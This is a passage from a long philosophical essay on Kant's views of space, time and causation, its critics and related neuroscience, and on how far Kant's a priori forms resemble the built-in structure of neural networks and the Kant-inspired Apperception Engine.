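Kant also thought the rival views failed. Isaac Newton's followers treated space and time as existing independently of everything in them. Kant mocked these as two infinite, eternal "non-entities" that exist only to contain everything else. Leibniz's followers treated space and time as relations that we abstract from experience. Kant objected that geometry would then lose its certainty.

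Early readers protested that time at least must be real. Even if the outside world were a dream, our own thoughts would change, and change takes time. Kant accepted the argument but replied that time is real only as the way we perceive ourselves. A being that could perceive us without time would not find any change. The reply is consistent, but it implies that we don't know even our own minds as they are in themselves.

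### Trendelenburg's neglected alternative

In 1840, the German philosopher Friedrich Adolf Trendelenburg accepted that the mind supplies space and time but asked why they couldn't be features of things as well. Specht's *F.A. Trendelenburg and the Neglected Alternative* traces the objection to reviews by H. A. Pistorius in the 1780s but credits Trendelenburg with doing the most to develop it.

Trendelenburg read Kant as arguing that space is a priori because it is necessary and universal, subjective because it is a priori, and therefore not objective. He rejected only the last step, arguing that a line can be both subjective and objective because a person can construct it in thought and then draw the same line on paper. He believed that motion, which occurs both in thought and in nature, produces space in both, and that this is why the two correspond.

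Kuno Fischer answered in 1865 that Kant had excluded this possibility rather than neglected it. He argued that if space existed independently of us, we would have to learn about it from experience, and geometry would no longer be necessary. He added that Trendelenburg's mental space would be a mere copy of the real one. Trendelenburg replied that it was a counterpart, and compared the two spaces to paired verses of a Greek chorus, which have the same metre although the singers move in opposite directions.

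Guyer (2004), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, also thinks that Kant meant to exclude the alternative, and reconstructs his argument. If geometry were true both of our representations and of things that exist apart from them, it might be necessarily true of the representations but only happen to be true of the things. Kant held that geometry is necessarily true of everything it applies to, so it can't apply to those things. Guyer calls this claim about necessity dubious. It seems possible that everything we perceive must fit a certain geometry, and that things beyond our perception happen to fit it too.

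Trendelenburg's objection therefore succeeds against Kant's conclusion as he stated it, though it does not prove that things in themselves are spatial. According to Rosefeldt in *Subject-Dependence and Trendelenburg's Gap*, the objection would still allow Kant to claim that we can never know whether they are. Kanterian sides with Trendelenburg in *The Ideality of Space and Time*, while Specht counts Rosefeldt among several recent defenders of Kant.

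A lesser-known objection of Trendelenburg's may be just as serious. If geometry depends on how human minds happen to work, a change in our minds would stop it being true. Kant can't rule out such a change, because he held that we can't know what our minds are like in themselves. He can say only that geometry is necessary while we have our present kind of experience. Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore later made similar criticisms.

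### Helmholtz and creatures on a sphere

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that we learn to perceive space by moving. When I turn my head, the scene shifts, and when I turn it back, the scene returns. Other changes, such as a lamp going out, don't depend on how I move. By noticing which changes we can produce and reverse, we learn where things are. Helmholtz also studied people wearing prisms that shift everything to one side. They miss when they first reach for an object, but soon learn to reach correctly.

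A Kantian can reply that Helmholtz's account explains how we learn to judge positions, but not how we come to represent anything as outside us at all. Kant's argument about location also applies to the learner in that account.

Helmholtz's case against the certainty of geometry is stronger. In an 1870 lecture, he imagined intelligent flat creatures living on the surface of a sphere, who know nothing of a third dimension. Their straightest lines are great circles, like the Earth's equator and meridians. Two such lines always meet twice, so they do enclose a space, contrary to Kant's example. The angles of a triangle with area A on a sphere of radius R add up to

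180° × (1 + A / πR²).

A triangle covering an eighth of the sphere has an area of πR²/2 and three right angles, which add up to 270°. But on a sphere the size of the Earth, the angles of a triangle covering one square kilometre add up to only about a millionth of a degree more than 180°. Creatures that never travelled far would probably adopt Euclid's geometry and might think it necessary, while those that surveyed larger areas would adopt a different one.

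Kant's defenders pointed out that we picture the sphere from outside, in ordinary Euclidean space. Helmholtz answered that we can imagine living in a curved three-dimensional space without viewing it from outside, by working out what we would see as we moved through it.

The existence of other geometries doesn't by itself refute Kant. He called Euclid's axioms synthetic, implying that one can deny them without contradiction, and nineteenth-century mathematicians confirmed this by developing consistent alternatives. Helmholtz's imagined creatures cast doubt on a different claim, that we know without measurement which geometry describes the world. Helmholtz conceded in 1878 that space could still be a form of intuition, as long as this form doesn't determine the axioms.

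### Relativity and the relativised a priori

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) gave physical grounds for this doubt. It describes gravity as curvature of space and time that depends on nearby matter. It predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice as much as it would if it only fell towards the Sun through Euclidean space. Measurements during a solar eclipse in 1919 favoured Einstein's figure. Experience therefore bears on which geometry is true of physical space, so Kant's argument from geometry loses its starting premise.

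One can still defend Kant by limiting his claim to the space we perceive and imagine, which may be Euclidean even if physical space is not. But Kant wanted to explain why geometry is certain to apply to physical objects, and this defence gives up that aim.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a different way to save part of Kant's view in *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920). He argued that Kant had used "a priori" to mean both true for all time and constitutive, that is, needed to define the objects a science studies. Relativity shows that no principle about space is safe from revision, but physicists still need constitutive principles to connect their mathematics to measurements. Reichenbach soon dropped this vocabulary and spoke of conventions instead.

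Michael Friedman revived the idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). Newton's law of gravity describes how bodies accelerate towards one another. Acceleration has no meaning until we define unaccelerated motion, which Newton's laws of motion do. Physicists had to accept the laws of motion before they could test the law of gravity by observation, so the laws of motion are a priori relative to Newton's theory. Einstein replaced them with the principle that freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths in curved space-time. This principle is a priori relative to his theory, while observation tests the equations linking curvature to matter.

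Followers of the philosopher W. V. Quine reject the distinction. In their view, evidence tests a theory as a whole, and a principle that seems a priori is just one that scientists are reluctant to give up. Friedman answers that the two kinds of principle have different roles, since without the laws of motion the law of gravity would be untestable, not just less well supported. This is a good reply, and it preserves Kant's insight that some assumptions make others testable. But it doesn't support Kant's view of the mind, because Friedman's principles come from particular scientific communities and change over time, while Kant's forms were supposed to belong to every human being.

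### Lorenz and inherited forms

In 1941, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that Kant's forms are a priori for each individual but that the species acquired them through evolution. A foal's hooves suit the steppe before it first walks, and a fish's fins suit water before it hatches. In the same way, a newborn's brain could order its sensations in space because ancestors whose brains did so survived more often.

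This offers a biological version of Trendelenburg's alternative. If the mind's form of space also fits the world, it does so because the world helped to select it. But the fit may be only approximate. Natural selection would favour perception that works at the scale of bodies and landscapes, and such perception might not work for atoms or galaxies.

Kantians object that Lorenz explained how humans came to have certain abilities, whereas Kant asked what makes experience and geometry possible. The theory of evolution also describes organisms that already exist in space and time, so in Kant's terms it concerns appearances and can't reveal whether things in themselves are spatial. Lorenz can fairly answer by claiming only to offer the best scientific account of why perception is reliable. But that account can't supply the necessity Kant wanted, since forms of perception that were useful in the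 past could still be wrong.

### Recordings from young rats

Neuroscientists have since tested whether rats need experience to develop a sense of space. Three kinds of cell in a rat's brain track its position or direction. A place cell fires in one part of the surroundings, a head direction cell fires when the animal faces a certain way, and a grid cell fires at many spots that form a regular hexagonal pattern. Some researchers had proposed that the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, contains a map of space. In 1978 they predicted that this map would not depend on experience, and they called it a Kantian a priori system.

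In 2010, two research groups recorded all three kinds of cell in rat pups. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* (Wills, Muessig and Cacucci, 2014) compared the results with what pups can do at each age.

| Development | Age in days |
|---|---|
| Pups start turning on the spot | 3 |
| Eyes open | 13 to 15 |
| Head direction cells work as in adults | 15 to 16 |
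| Place cells fire, mostly unreliably | 16 (the earliest age tested) |
| Pups make their first short trips from the nest | about 15 to 16 |
| Pups explore much more | about 18 to 19 |
| Grid cells show a stable pattern | 20 |
| Place cells may reach maturity | about 45 |

Pups that had spent more time in the recording box did not have better-tuned cells. Scientific American's *Lost?* quotes Linda Palmer, who co-wrote a commentary on the two studies, as saying the sense of space is "partly innate".

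The evidence that cells develop without experience of space is strongest for head-direction cells, which work before pups explore much. But by then the pups have been turning and crawling among their littermates for days, which may help set up the system. Grid cells appear only after pups have begun to explore, so the 2010 recordings can't show that these cells develop without such experience.

Later experiments restricted young rats' experience of geometry. *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development* (2023) reports that rats raised inside opaque spheres, without corners or upright walls, were slow to form regular grid patterns in an open box but did so after brief training. Rats raised in opaque cubes had normal patterns from the start. Some experience of boundaries therefore seems necessary, though very little is enough. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity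 precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) further supports an inborn basis. The grid pattern repeats in two directions, so the joint activity of many grid cells traces a surface shaped like a doughnut, and this organisation appears before pups navigate. However, Farooq and Dragoi, in *Geometric experience sculpts the development and dynamics of hippocampal sequential cell assemblies*, compared rats raised in translucent spheres with rats raised in box-shaped cages and concluded that experience of geometry shapes how groups of hippocampal cells come to fire in sequence.

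It is also unclear what grid cells represent. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023), in *Are grid cells used for navigation?*, dispute the common view that these cells measure distance on a single scale for all of space, which would fit Kant's claim that space is one and the same everywhere. They point out that the regular pattern seen in empty boxes breaks down in more complex surroundings.

Even a fully inborn map of space would support Leibniz against Locke more than it would support Kant. In a 1790 reply to a critic, Kant denied that the representation of space is innate. He said that the mind produces it when the senses first give it something to order, and that only the capacity to do so is inborn. He argued that nobody can represent objects as outside themselves without representing space, which could be true whether a rat's grid cells develop before or after it leaves the nest.

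## Are causal laws supplied by the mind, or must nature cooperate?

Kant thought the mind supplies certain basic concepts as well as space and time. He most wanted to defend the concept of cause, because David Hume had argued that nothing we observe shows one event making another happen.

### What Kant took from Hume

When one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball move and then the second. Hume pointed out that studying the first motion, however closely, doesn't reveal the second, which could have failed to happen without contradiction. Yet we think an effect has to follow its cause. Hume traced this idea of necessity to habit. After we have seen many similar cases, one event leads us to expect the other, and we mistake our feeling of expectation for a connection between the events.

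Kant wrote that remembering Hume "first interrupted my dogmatic slumber". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), he had almost certainly read Hume in translation by the mid-1760s, and in 1766 he argued, much as Hume had, that only experience can tell us what causes what. He later gave up this view but still agreed with Hume that the concept of a cause doesn't contain its effect, that the senses don't show us necessity, and that observed cases can't establish a rule that has no exceptions.

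Kant denied that the idea of necessity comes from habit, because a habit is a fact about us, while a claim about causes is supposed to be about the events. In his example, "When the sun shines on the stone, it gets warm" describes what someone has perceived so far. "The sun warms the stone" means that the warmth must follow, for any observer at any time. Kant held that the mind turns the first judgement into the second by adding the concept of cause.

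### The categories

Cause is one of Kant's twelve categories, the basic concepts that he thought we must have to experience objects. He took them from the forms of judgement in logic. The form "if A, then B" gives the category of cause, and the form "A is B" gives substance, a lasting thing that has properties. If these forms belong to thinking itself, we don't need experience to acquire the concepts.

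But a concept we can't help using might still fit nothing in the world. Kant's Transcendental Deduction tries to rule this out. Lawyers then used "deduction" to mean a proof of someone's right to something, and Kant wanted to prove our right to apply the categories. In outline, he argued that I can call many perceptions mine only if I can hold them together in one consciousness. No perception contains its own connection to the others, so I have to combine them. Combining them into the thought of an object means making a judgement, and this uses the forms of judgement and so the categories. Anything I can experience as an object must therefore fall under the categories.

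Critics complain that this doesn't show that the categories apply to the particular things around us. Westphal, in *Kant's Transcendental Deduction of the Categories*, replies that Kant aimed more narrowly to show that nobody can think even "I think ..." without using the categories in some judgement. Kant argued separately, in the Second Analogy of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that every event has a cause.

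### The house and the ship

Suppose I look at a house. I see the roof first and then the ground floor, but I could have started at the bottom. My perceptions come one after another, although the parts of the house all exist at once. Now suppose I watch a ship drift downstream. I see it higher up the river and then lower down, and I couldn't have had these perceptions in the opposite order.

In both cases, I have only a series of perceptions. I can't compare them with time itself, because nobody perceives time apart from the things in it. Kant asked what allows me to treat the second series, but not the first, as the perception of an event, and he answered that a rule makes the order necessary. To judge that the ship has moved, I must assume that something in the earlier state of affairs led to the later one according to a rule. That is what it means for an event to have a cause, so we can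 experience events only if we take them to have causes.

Some causes seem to occur at the same time as their effects. A stove heats a room while it burns, and a lead ball keeps a dent in a cushion for as long as it lies there. Kant answered that a cause comes before its effect in order, even if no time passes between them. Putting the ball on a smooth cushion produces a dent, but a dent in a cushion doesn't produce a lead ball.

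Kant needs every event to have some cause in the preceding state of the world, but the cause doesn't have to be the event we noticed just before. The current causes the ship's position downstream, not the ship's earlier position upstream. So Arthur Schopenhauer's 1813 objection that day follows night although night doesn't cause day doesn't refute Kant.

### Strawson's charge

In 1966, the philosopher P. F. Strawson wrote that Kant's argument "proceeds by a non sequitur of numbing grossness" (quoted in Cao, *A Defense of the Second Analogy*).

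Suppose the ship passes a mill and then a bridge, and I see each event as it happens. Then I must see the ship at the mill first. This necessity is conceptual, and it is conditional on the events occurring in that order and on my perceiving each without delay. Kant seems to conclude that the ship had to go from the mill to the bridge. That would be a causal necessity, and it doesn't follow, since nothing in the argument rules out the ship dropping anchor at the mill. Langton's *Causality and Community* distinguishes two mistakes that this objection attributes to Kant, confusing perceptions with events and confusing conceptual necessity with causal necessity.

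Langton suggests that Strawson may have neglected Kant's idealism, the view that the objects we know are appearances and not things in themselves. If the ship is an appearance, its movement isn't entirely separate from the way we must connect our perceptions of it, so the step from perceptions to events is much shorter. The reply is fair as a reading of Kant, but it can't persuade anyone who rejects his idealism.

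A better reply starts from how we tell events from unchanging scenes. Fitton (2023) explains in *Kantian Circularity* that nothing within the perceptions marks the difference. I see the parts of a house in one order and the positions of a ship in one order, and nothing in either series shows that it couldn't have been reversed. I therefore can't start from irreversible perceptions and infer an event. I need some prior grounds for thinking that the ship moved, such as the rule that a current carries floating things downstream. On this reading, causal rules come in at the start, because we need them to judge that anything happened, so Kant doesn't confuse one kind of necessity with another. Cao also argues that Strawson mistook Kant's strategy.

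This version of the argument is much stronger, but it still does not show that we need a necessary law. Hume could say that a well-tested generalisation about rivers, held from habit, lets us recognise a moving ship just as well.

### Some cause or the same cause

Even if every event has a cause, the same cause might not always have the same effect. The philosopher Lewis White Beck separated these two principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality* explains, and thought Kant meant to prove only that every event has some cause. Prediction also requires that the same cause always have the same effect. If sunlight warmed stones on one day and froze them on the next, each event could still have a cause, but we would not know what to expect.

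Commentators disagree about which principle the Second Analogy supports. Vatansever (2018) contrasts Gerd Buchdahl's modest reading, in which Kant answers only Hume's doubts about causation, with Michael Friedman's strong reading, in which Kant also answers the problem of induction. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, questions the usual assumption that Kant saw a real difference between having a cause and falling under a universal causal law. Kant's wording favours the strong reading. He wrote that the concept of cause contains "a strict universality of the rule", and that what happens must follow from the earlier state "always and necessarily".

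Kant did not think we can work out particular laws by thought alone. They "stand under" the general principle, but we have to learn them from experience. His model was Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers needed observations of planets and moons to find it, but Kant thought it counted as necessary because the reasoning from those observations also relied on laws of motion that he believed he could prove a priori.

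The strong principle still doesn't guarantee that we can learn any laws. Suppose that what a stone does in sunlight depends on a thousand conditions, including its exact shape and the positions of the planets, and that the same combination never occurs twice. Every event could then have a cause, and the same cause would always have the same effect, but nobody could discover what sunlight does to stones.

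### Red cinnabar and black cinnabar

Kant saw that experience needs regularity in what we sense. Someone who has often handled cinnabar, a heavy red mineral, will think of its weight on seeing its colour. In the first edition of the *Critique*, Kant remarked that if cinnabar were now red and now black, now light and now heavy, we would never have the chance to connect its colour with its weight in imagination. He gave the similar examples of a person who changed from one animal shape into another, and of land covered with fruit on one midsummer's day and with snow on the next.

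Hume explained our belief in causes by habit, but a habit can form only if similar things keep happening together. Kant used the term "affinity" for whatever in the appearances makes it possible to associate them.

Kant argued that affinity, the fitness of appearances to be associated with one another, can't be an accident. If it were, a person might have many perceptions that never came together in one mind. He thought this impossible, because perceptions belong to a person only if they belong to a single self-consciousness. Whatever appears to someone must therefore be fit for association. He added that his theory made this "easily comprehensible". On his account, the mind unites appearances according to its rules, and this produces the regularities we observe.

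Kant was less confident in another passage, which appears in both editions. He imagined appearances so varied in content that even the sharpest mind couldn't find the slightest similarity between any two. He called this "quite conceivable" and said we would then have no general concepts and no understanding at all. Experience requires some similarity among the things we meet, but we can't tell in advance how much there will be.

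### An order we must presuppose

Kant took up this worry again in the introduction to the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). The categories guarantee that nature has causal laws, but not that the particular laws are few enough, or alike enough, for us to sort things into kinds or explain one law by another. The laws might be endlessly varied, in which case science could never begin.

Kant called the kind of judgement we use to find order among particulars reflecting judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that ordinary "determining" judgement applies a general concept we already have, while reflecting judgement starts from a particular thing and looks for the general concept. A naturalist uses reflecting judgement when she finds a strange beetle and asks what it has in common with known ones.

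This search makes sense only if there is something to find, so Kant held that we must presuppose the "purposiveness" of nature. Teufel (2025), in *Kant and Teleology*, describes this principle as a demand that we approach the world assuming it contains order we can grasp. The name comes from a comparison with made things. A hammer fits the concept of a hammer because its maker had that concept in mind. We look at nature as if its products fitted concepts in a similar way, without claiming that anyone designed them. Scientists express the same assumption in familiar maxims, such as that nature takes the shortest path and makes no leaps.

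Kant held that judgement prescribes this principle to itself, not to nature. When we find that many laws follow from a few, he wrote, we are as pleased as if we had had a stroke of luck, although we had to assume such unity without being able to prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant and Hume concludes that his general causal principles give us knowledge that nature is sufficiently uniform. That may be right about whether laws exist, but it goes too far if "sufficiently" means uniform enough for people to discover them, because in 1790 Kant treated that degree of uniformity as something we can only assume.

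### Westphal's argument against idealism

Kant could still claim that the mind guarantees the minimum regularity that experience needs. Westphal denies this in *Kant, Hegel, and the Transcendental Material Conditions of Possible Experience*, and finds the same objection in Hegel's early writings.

Westphal accepts that experience requires affinity but argues that Kant misunderstood the necessity involved, which is conditional. If someone has unified, self-conscious experience, the contents of that experience must be regular enough to associate. We can therefore infer the regularity from the fact that we have experience, but this doesn't explain why the regularity is there. Similarly, a fire shows that there was oxygen in the room without being the source of that oxygen.

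Kant's idealism can't supply the missing explanation, because on that view the mind contributes only the form of experience, while the content comes from outside. Affinity concerns the similarities and differences within that content. If the mind produced those, it would have to produce at least some of what we sense, which Kant always denied. Westphal concludes that experience depends on a fact about the world that the mind doesn't create. An argument about what experience requires can thus support realism, the view that the world has an order independent of us. Trendelenburg similarly objected that space can be both a condition of our experience and a feature of things.

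In *Three Problems in Westphal's Transcendental Proof of Realism*, Kannisto (2012) answers that Westphal confuses a condition for applying a form with part of the form itself. Having coffee in the pot is a condition for pouring it but isn't part of the pouring. Likewise, the mind can relate sensations only if they have suitable properties, and those properties belong to the given content. For example, two red things share a property, but according to Kannisto they stand in no relation until a mind compares them. Kant's division between given matter and imposed form therefore survives. Kannisto adds that Kant doesn't have to explain why affinity exists, any more than a physicist has to explain why there was a Big Bang.

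This reply defends Kant against the charge of contradiction, but it seriously weakens his position. Kannisto grants that the matter of sensation must have some order before the mind arranges it, and that idealism can't explain where that order comes from. Kant had said that he could explain it easily. The reply also requires us to think of things in themselves as having some regularity of their own, which fits badly with Kant's claim that we know nothing about what they are like. So Westphal is right on the main point that, even if the mind supplies the concept of cause, nature has to supply material regular enough for it.

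### Neither copied nor implanted

If the categories fit what we experience, the fit needs an explanation. At the end of the second-edition Deduction, Kant compared the possible explanations to theories about how living things arise.

Kant compared the idea that experience produces the categories to life arising from lifeless matter, and he rejected it because experience can't yield necessity. Another possibility is that a creator implanted the categories in us and arranged for them to agree with the laws of nature. Kant compared this to preformation, the theory that an organism exists ready-made in the egg or seed and only has to grow. His own view resembled epigenesis, the theory that an organism's parts form gradually. He thought that the mind produces the categories through its own activity, and that they make experience possible.

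Kant's main objection to preformation was that implanted categories would lack necessity. If the categories were implanted, we could say only that our minds can't help connecting the sun's light with the stone's warmth, not that the two are connected in the objects. Kant remarked that this is exactly what a sceptic wants. The objection also counts against Lorenz's view that we inherited such forms through evolution.

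Kant called the categories "originally acquired" in the 1790 reply in which he denied that the representation of space is innate. He borrowed the phrase from legal theory, where original acquisition means coming to own something that nobody owned before, rather than inheriting or buying it. He held that, as with space, only the capacity to produce the categories is inborn. Less is innate on this view than on Leibniz's, but Kant couldn't say why we have this capacity and not another.

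### Maimon's doubt

Salomon Maimon, a self-taught philosopher from Lithuania, sent Kant his comments on the *Critique*, and Kant replied that none of his critics had understood him so well. Kant had argued that if we experience events as necessarily connected, we must be using the category of cause. Maimon asked whether we do in fact experience them that way. Perhaps we only expect the stone to get warm, as an animal might, and mistake a strong expectation for necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Salomon Maimon* reports that he compared Kant's arguments to "castles in the air", since they may be valid and still lack the fact they depend on.

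Maimon also asked how we know where to apply the category. Suppose that the sun shines on a stone, a church bell rings, and the stone gets warm. Kant's test for a cause is that the order of perceptions follows a rule, but we can make up a rule for any order, including a rule that the bell warms the stone. We can rule out the bell because stones warm up on sunny days without bells and don't warm up when bells ring at night, but this relies on regularities in what we perceive. We couldn't have identified the sun as the cause from the category alone, and Hume would have identified it in the same way.

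Fitton points to a third objection, which concerns logic. Kant derived the concept of cause from the form "if A, then B", but Maimon suspected that logicians had taken this form from causal judgements. If so, Kant's derivation is circular. A Kantian could cite non-causal if-then statements, such as "if a triangle has two equal sides, it has two equal angles", but this can be restated without "if" as "every triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles". To avoid the circularity, Kant needs a use of "if" that is neither causal nor replaceable in this way.

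How much Maimon's objection damages Kant's argument depends on what that argument assumes. If it assumes that we have knowledge of necessary connections, as in physics, a sceptic can deny the assumption. The argument from the house and the ship assumes only that we can tell a change from an unchanging scene, which few sceptics about causation would deny.

### Stroud's objection

Transcendental arguments like Kant's are usually meant to refute a sceptic using something the sceptic already accepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains.

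In 1968, the philosopher Barry Stroud raised a general difficulty that Schüz calls the substitution objection in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*. Whenever someone says that experience requires X to be true, a sceptic can answer that it requires only that we believe X. To tell the ship from the house, perhaps I must believe that events have causes, but it doesn't follow that they do. Kant would have replied that these events are appearances, so what we must think about them is true of them. But anyone who, like Strawson, wants Kant's argument without his idealism can't give this reply.

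Many philosophers have accepted the objection and lowered their aims. In *Transcendental Arguments*, Stern defends modest versions of these arguments, which show only how things must appear to us or what we must believe about them. Schüz challenges the consensus that the more ambitious versions fail. A modest conclusion still has some value, because a sceptic about causes couldn't then consistently give up believing in them. But Hume had already said that we can't help believing in causes, so a modest conclusion doesn't refute him.

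The cinnabar argument is harder to weaken in this way. Believing that cinnabar is always red and heavy would not help anyone whose samples kept changing. The habit forms only if the perceptions themselves are regular, so experience here requires an actual regularity and not just a belief in one. This requirement applies only to perceptions, though, so a long, orderly dream would meet it. It also applies only to the past. Cinnabar has been stable enough for us to form a concept of it, but that doesn't show that it will be red tomorrow.

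## How far does the comparison between Kant's forms and a network's built-in structure hold?

Kant asked what a mind must contribute before it can learn anything from its senses. The same question applies to neural networks, and several writers on AI think his answer does too, at least in part.

### Structure before the first training step

*What is there in the neural network before learning happens*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that networks that start with different random weights learn similar functions from the same data. It concludes that a network may have "a characteristic way of learning" before it has learned anything. It presents Hume, Leibniz and Kant as forerunners of this idea, in contrast to Locke, who compared the mind before experience to "white paper".

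Its main example is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output on x changes as each weight increases. If a model simply multiplies its input by one weight, K(x, x′) is x times x′. A training step that raises the output on 2 by 1 then raises the output on 3 by 1.5 and lowers the output on −3 by 1.5. The model has had no examples of 3 or −3, so the way it generalises to them comes from its design.

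The kernel stays almost fixed during training only in extremely wide networks. In the essay's view, what matters is that structure exists before training, but it ends with the question of whether this structure changes as the network learns. If it does, it is unlike Kant's forms, which experience can't revise. The kernel also only makes some functions easier to learn than others, so in this respect it is closer to the veins in Leibniz's marble, which the essay also mentions, than to anything in Kant.

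Solomonoff induction gives a closer parallel. It is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The observations arrive as a string of digits, and the method can't learn from the string that they have an order, because without one there would be no next digit to predict. It also assumes that some program generates the digits, which is loosely like assuming that events have causes.

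Space has no such role. A photograph would arrive as one long string, and the method would arrange the digits in rows and columns only if that gave a shorter description. Kant's view of time therefore fits this learner better than his view of space. The fit is incomplete even for time. Kant used his example of the house to distinguish the order of our perceptions from the order of events, and the order of the digits corresponds only to the order of perceptions.

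### A transformer that can't learn order

Transformers provide a case in which one can prove that data can't replace built-in structure. Suppose a transformer has no positional code and every position can draw on every other. For an input of two tokens, A and B, the new content at A's position is

y_A = w_AA · v_A + w_AB · v_B,

where v_A and v_B are computed from the two tokens and the weights w_AA and w_AB depend only on which tokens they are. Swapping the tokens swaps the two outputs and changes nothing else, and the same is true of every later layer. If the final answer depends on the average over both positions, "A B" and "B A" always get the same answer.

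Now suppose the right answer is 1 when A comes first and 0 when B does, and that both orders are equally common. The network has to give the same answer for both orders, so its lowest possible average squared error is 0.25, which it gets by answering 0.5. This limit holds for any setting of its weights, so more training data can't lower it.

A causal mask changes this by letting each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the table, A has content 1 and B has content 3, and each position takes a plain average of the contents it can draw on.

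| Input | Contents without a mask | Average | Contents with a mask | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 2, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| B A | 2, 2 | 2 | 3, 2 | 2.5 |

With the mask, the two orders give different averages, and subtracting the average from 2.5 gives the right answer in both cases. (Taking the answer from the last position alone would also reveal the order, but only because the engineer has then treated that position differently.)

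A transformer needs some sensitivity to order before it can learn about order from examples. This closely matches Kant's argument that we couldn't notice one event following another unless we already represented time.

But a transformer needs less built-in structure than Kant's form of time provides. A learned positional code gives each position a different label, and at first nothing in the labels indicates that position 2 lies between positions 1 and 3. The engineer has to make the positions distinguishable, but the network can learn their order from data. Even with no information about order, a transformer can learn a great deal, such as which words tend to occur in the same document, whereas Kant thought that without time we would have no experience at all.

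### A program built to Kant's plan

The computer scientist Richard Evans and his colleagues built a program, the Apperception Engine, with a design taken from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. "Apperception" here means combining sensory input into a coherent whole.

In *Making sense of sensory input*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) describe an engine that receives a series of sensor readings, some of them missing, along with basic constraints, such as that a sensor is either on or off. The engine searches for a theory consisting of objects, starting conditions and general rules that together reproduce the readings. For example, two sensors might give the readings in the first two rows below.

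| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
| Unseen object c | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

One theory adds an unseen object, c, and arranges a, b and c in a ring, where each takes on the previous state of its neighbour. This theory fills every gap. For instance, it implies that a is off at moment 5. Another theory omits c and has each sensor cycle through three hidden states. The engine scores a theory by counting its starting facts and the terms in its rules, and it selects the ring because the ring scores 12 and the hidden states score 16.

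A theory must also satisfy four unity conditions based on Kant:

- Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects.
- Conceptual unity requires every concept to belong to a set of exclusive alternatives, such as on and off, or to a relation that links each object to exactly one other.
- Static unity requires everything true at one moment to be consistent with the constraints.
- Temporal unity requires causal rules to connect each moment to the next.

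The engine searches through templates that allow more and more objects, concepts and rules. For each template, a logic solver finds the lowest-scoring theory that meets all the conditions. The engine keeps the best theory it finds within the time limit, which was four hours in the experiments.

The inputs averaged less than 300 bits, and the researchers counted a prediction as correct only if every hidden value was right. The engine solved 249 of 256 tasks with a row of 11 cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours' states, and it had to work out which cells were neighbours. It also correctly continued 23 of 30 letter sequences, including "b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e", where the next letter is b, and solved 22 of 30 rhythms and tunes. In 18 of 20 tasks with moving objects, it correctly located those hidden behind others. Ordinary neural networks did much worse,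 but each had trained only on the one short sequence it was tested on, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks with earlier training.

### What the Kantian conditions contribute

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) reports that performance falls noticeably when any of the four unity conditions is switched off. The figures in the 2019 paper are less clear and cover only two of the four conditions, along with the preference for low-scoring theories.

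| Version of the engine | Rows of cells | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without the preference for low scores | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |

Conceptual unity is essential partly because the engine treats any fact as true until an incompatible one replaces it. Without exclusive alternatives, no facts are incompatible, so a sensor that has ever been on stays on forever. Spatial unity hardly mattered, but in the rhythm tasks the information supplied with the problem already guaranteed it.

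Evans and colleagues also prove that every valid input has some theory that meets all four unity conditions. One can always build such a theory by giving each sensor a separate hidden state for every moment, which amounts to a lookup table. The conditions therefore don't distinguish good theories from useless ones, even for random readings. Making that distinction requires a preference for simple theories, which Kant's conditions don't include. Removing this preference did little harm in two of the three domains, probably because the search tries simple templates early. The proof fits Kant's admission that the categories don't guarantee laws simple enough for us to discover.

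The original engine also can't tolerate errors in its data. A single wrong reading makes it produce a complicated explanation, and in one test any mislabelling made its predictions no better than chance. A more tolerant version was still 88 percent accurate with 30 percent of the readings wrong. However, on clean data it needed sequences of 30 moments to reach full accuracy, while the original needed 10.

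*The Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2022) describes a version that follows Kant more closely. It receives 50 noisy readings from two light sensors, one at a time, and must group those that belong to the same moment. Kant raised this problem with the house. There are 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, ways to group the readings. The engine found the right one, along with two concepts (in effect, light and dark), an unseen third sensor and a simple rule for how darkness moves between the sensors.

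To build the engine, Evans had to choose between readings of Kant. Some commentators think that to perceive one event following another, we need only assume that some causal rule connects them. Evans requires the engine to find the rule, because a program that only assumed a rule existed couldn't predict anything. This is a good engineering reason, but it doesn't settle what Kant meant.

Evans lists several ways the engine falls short of Kant's account. It gets the whole sequence at once and starts with lasting sensors, whereas Kant thought we have to construct lasting objects. Its space records only which things are inside which, and it has no self-consciousness.

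### Perception as prediction

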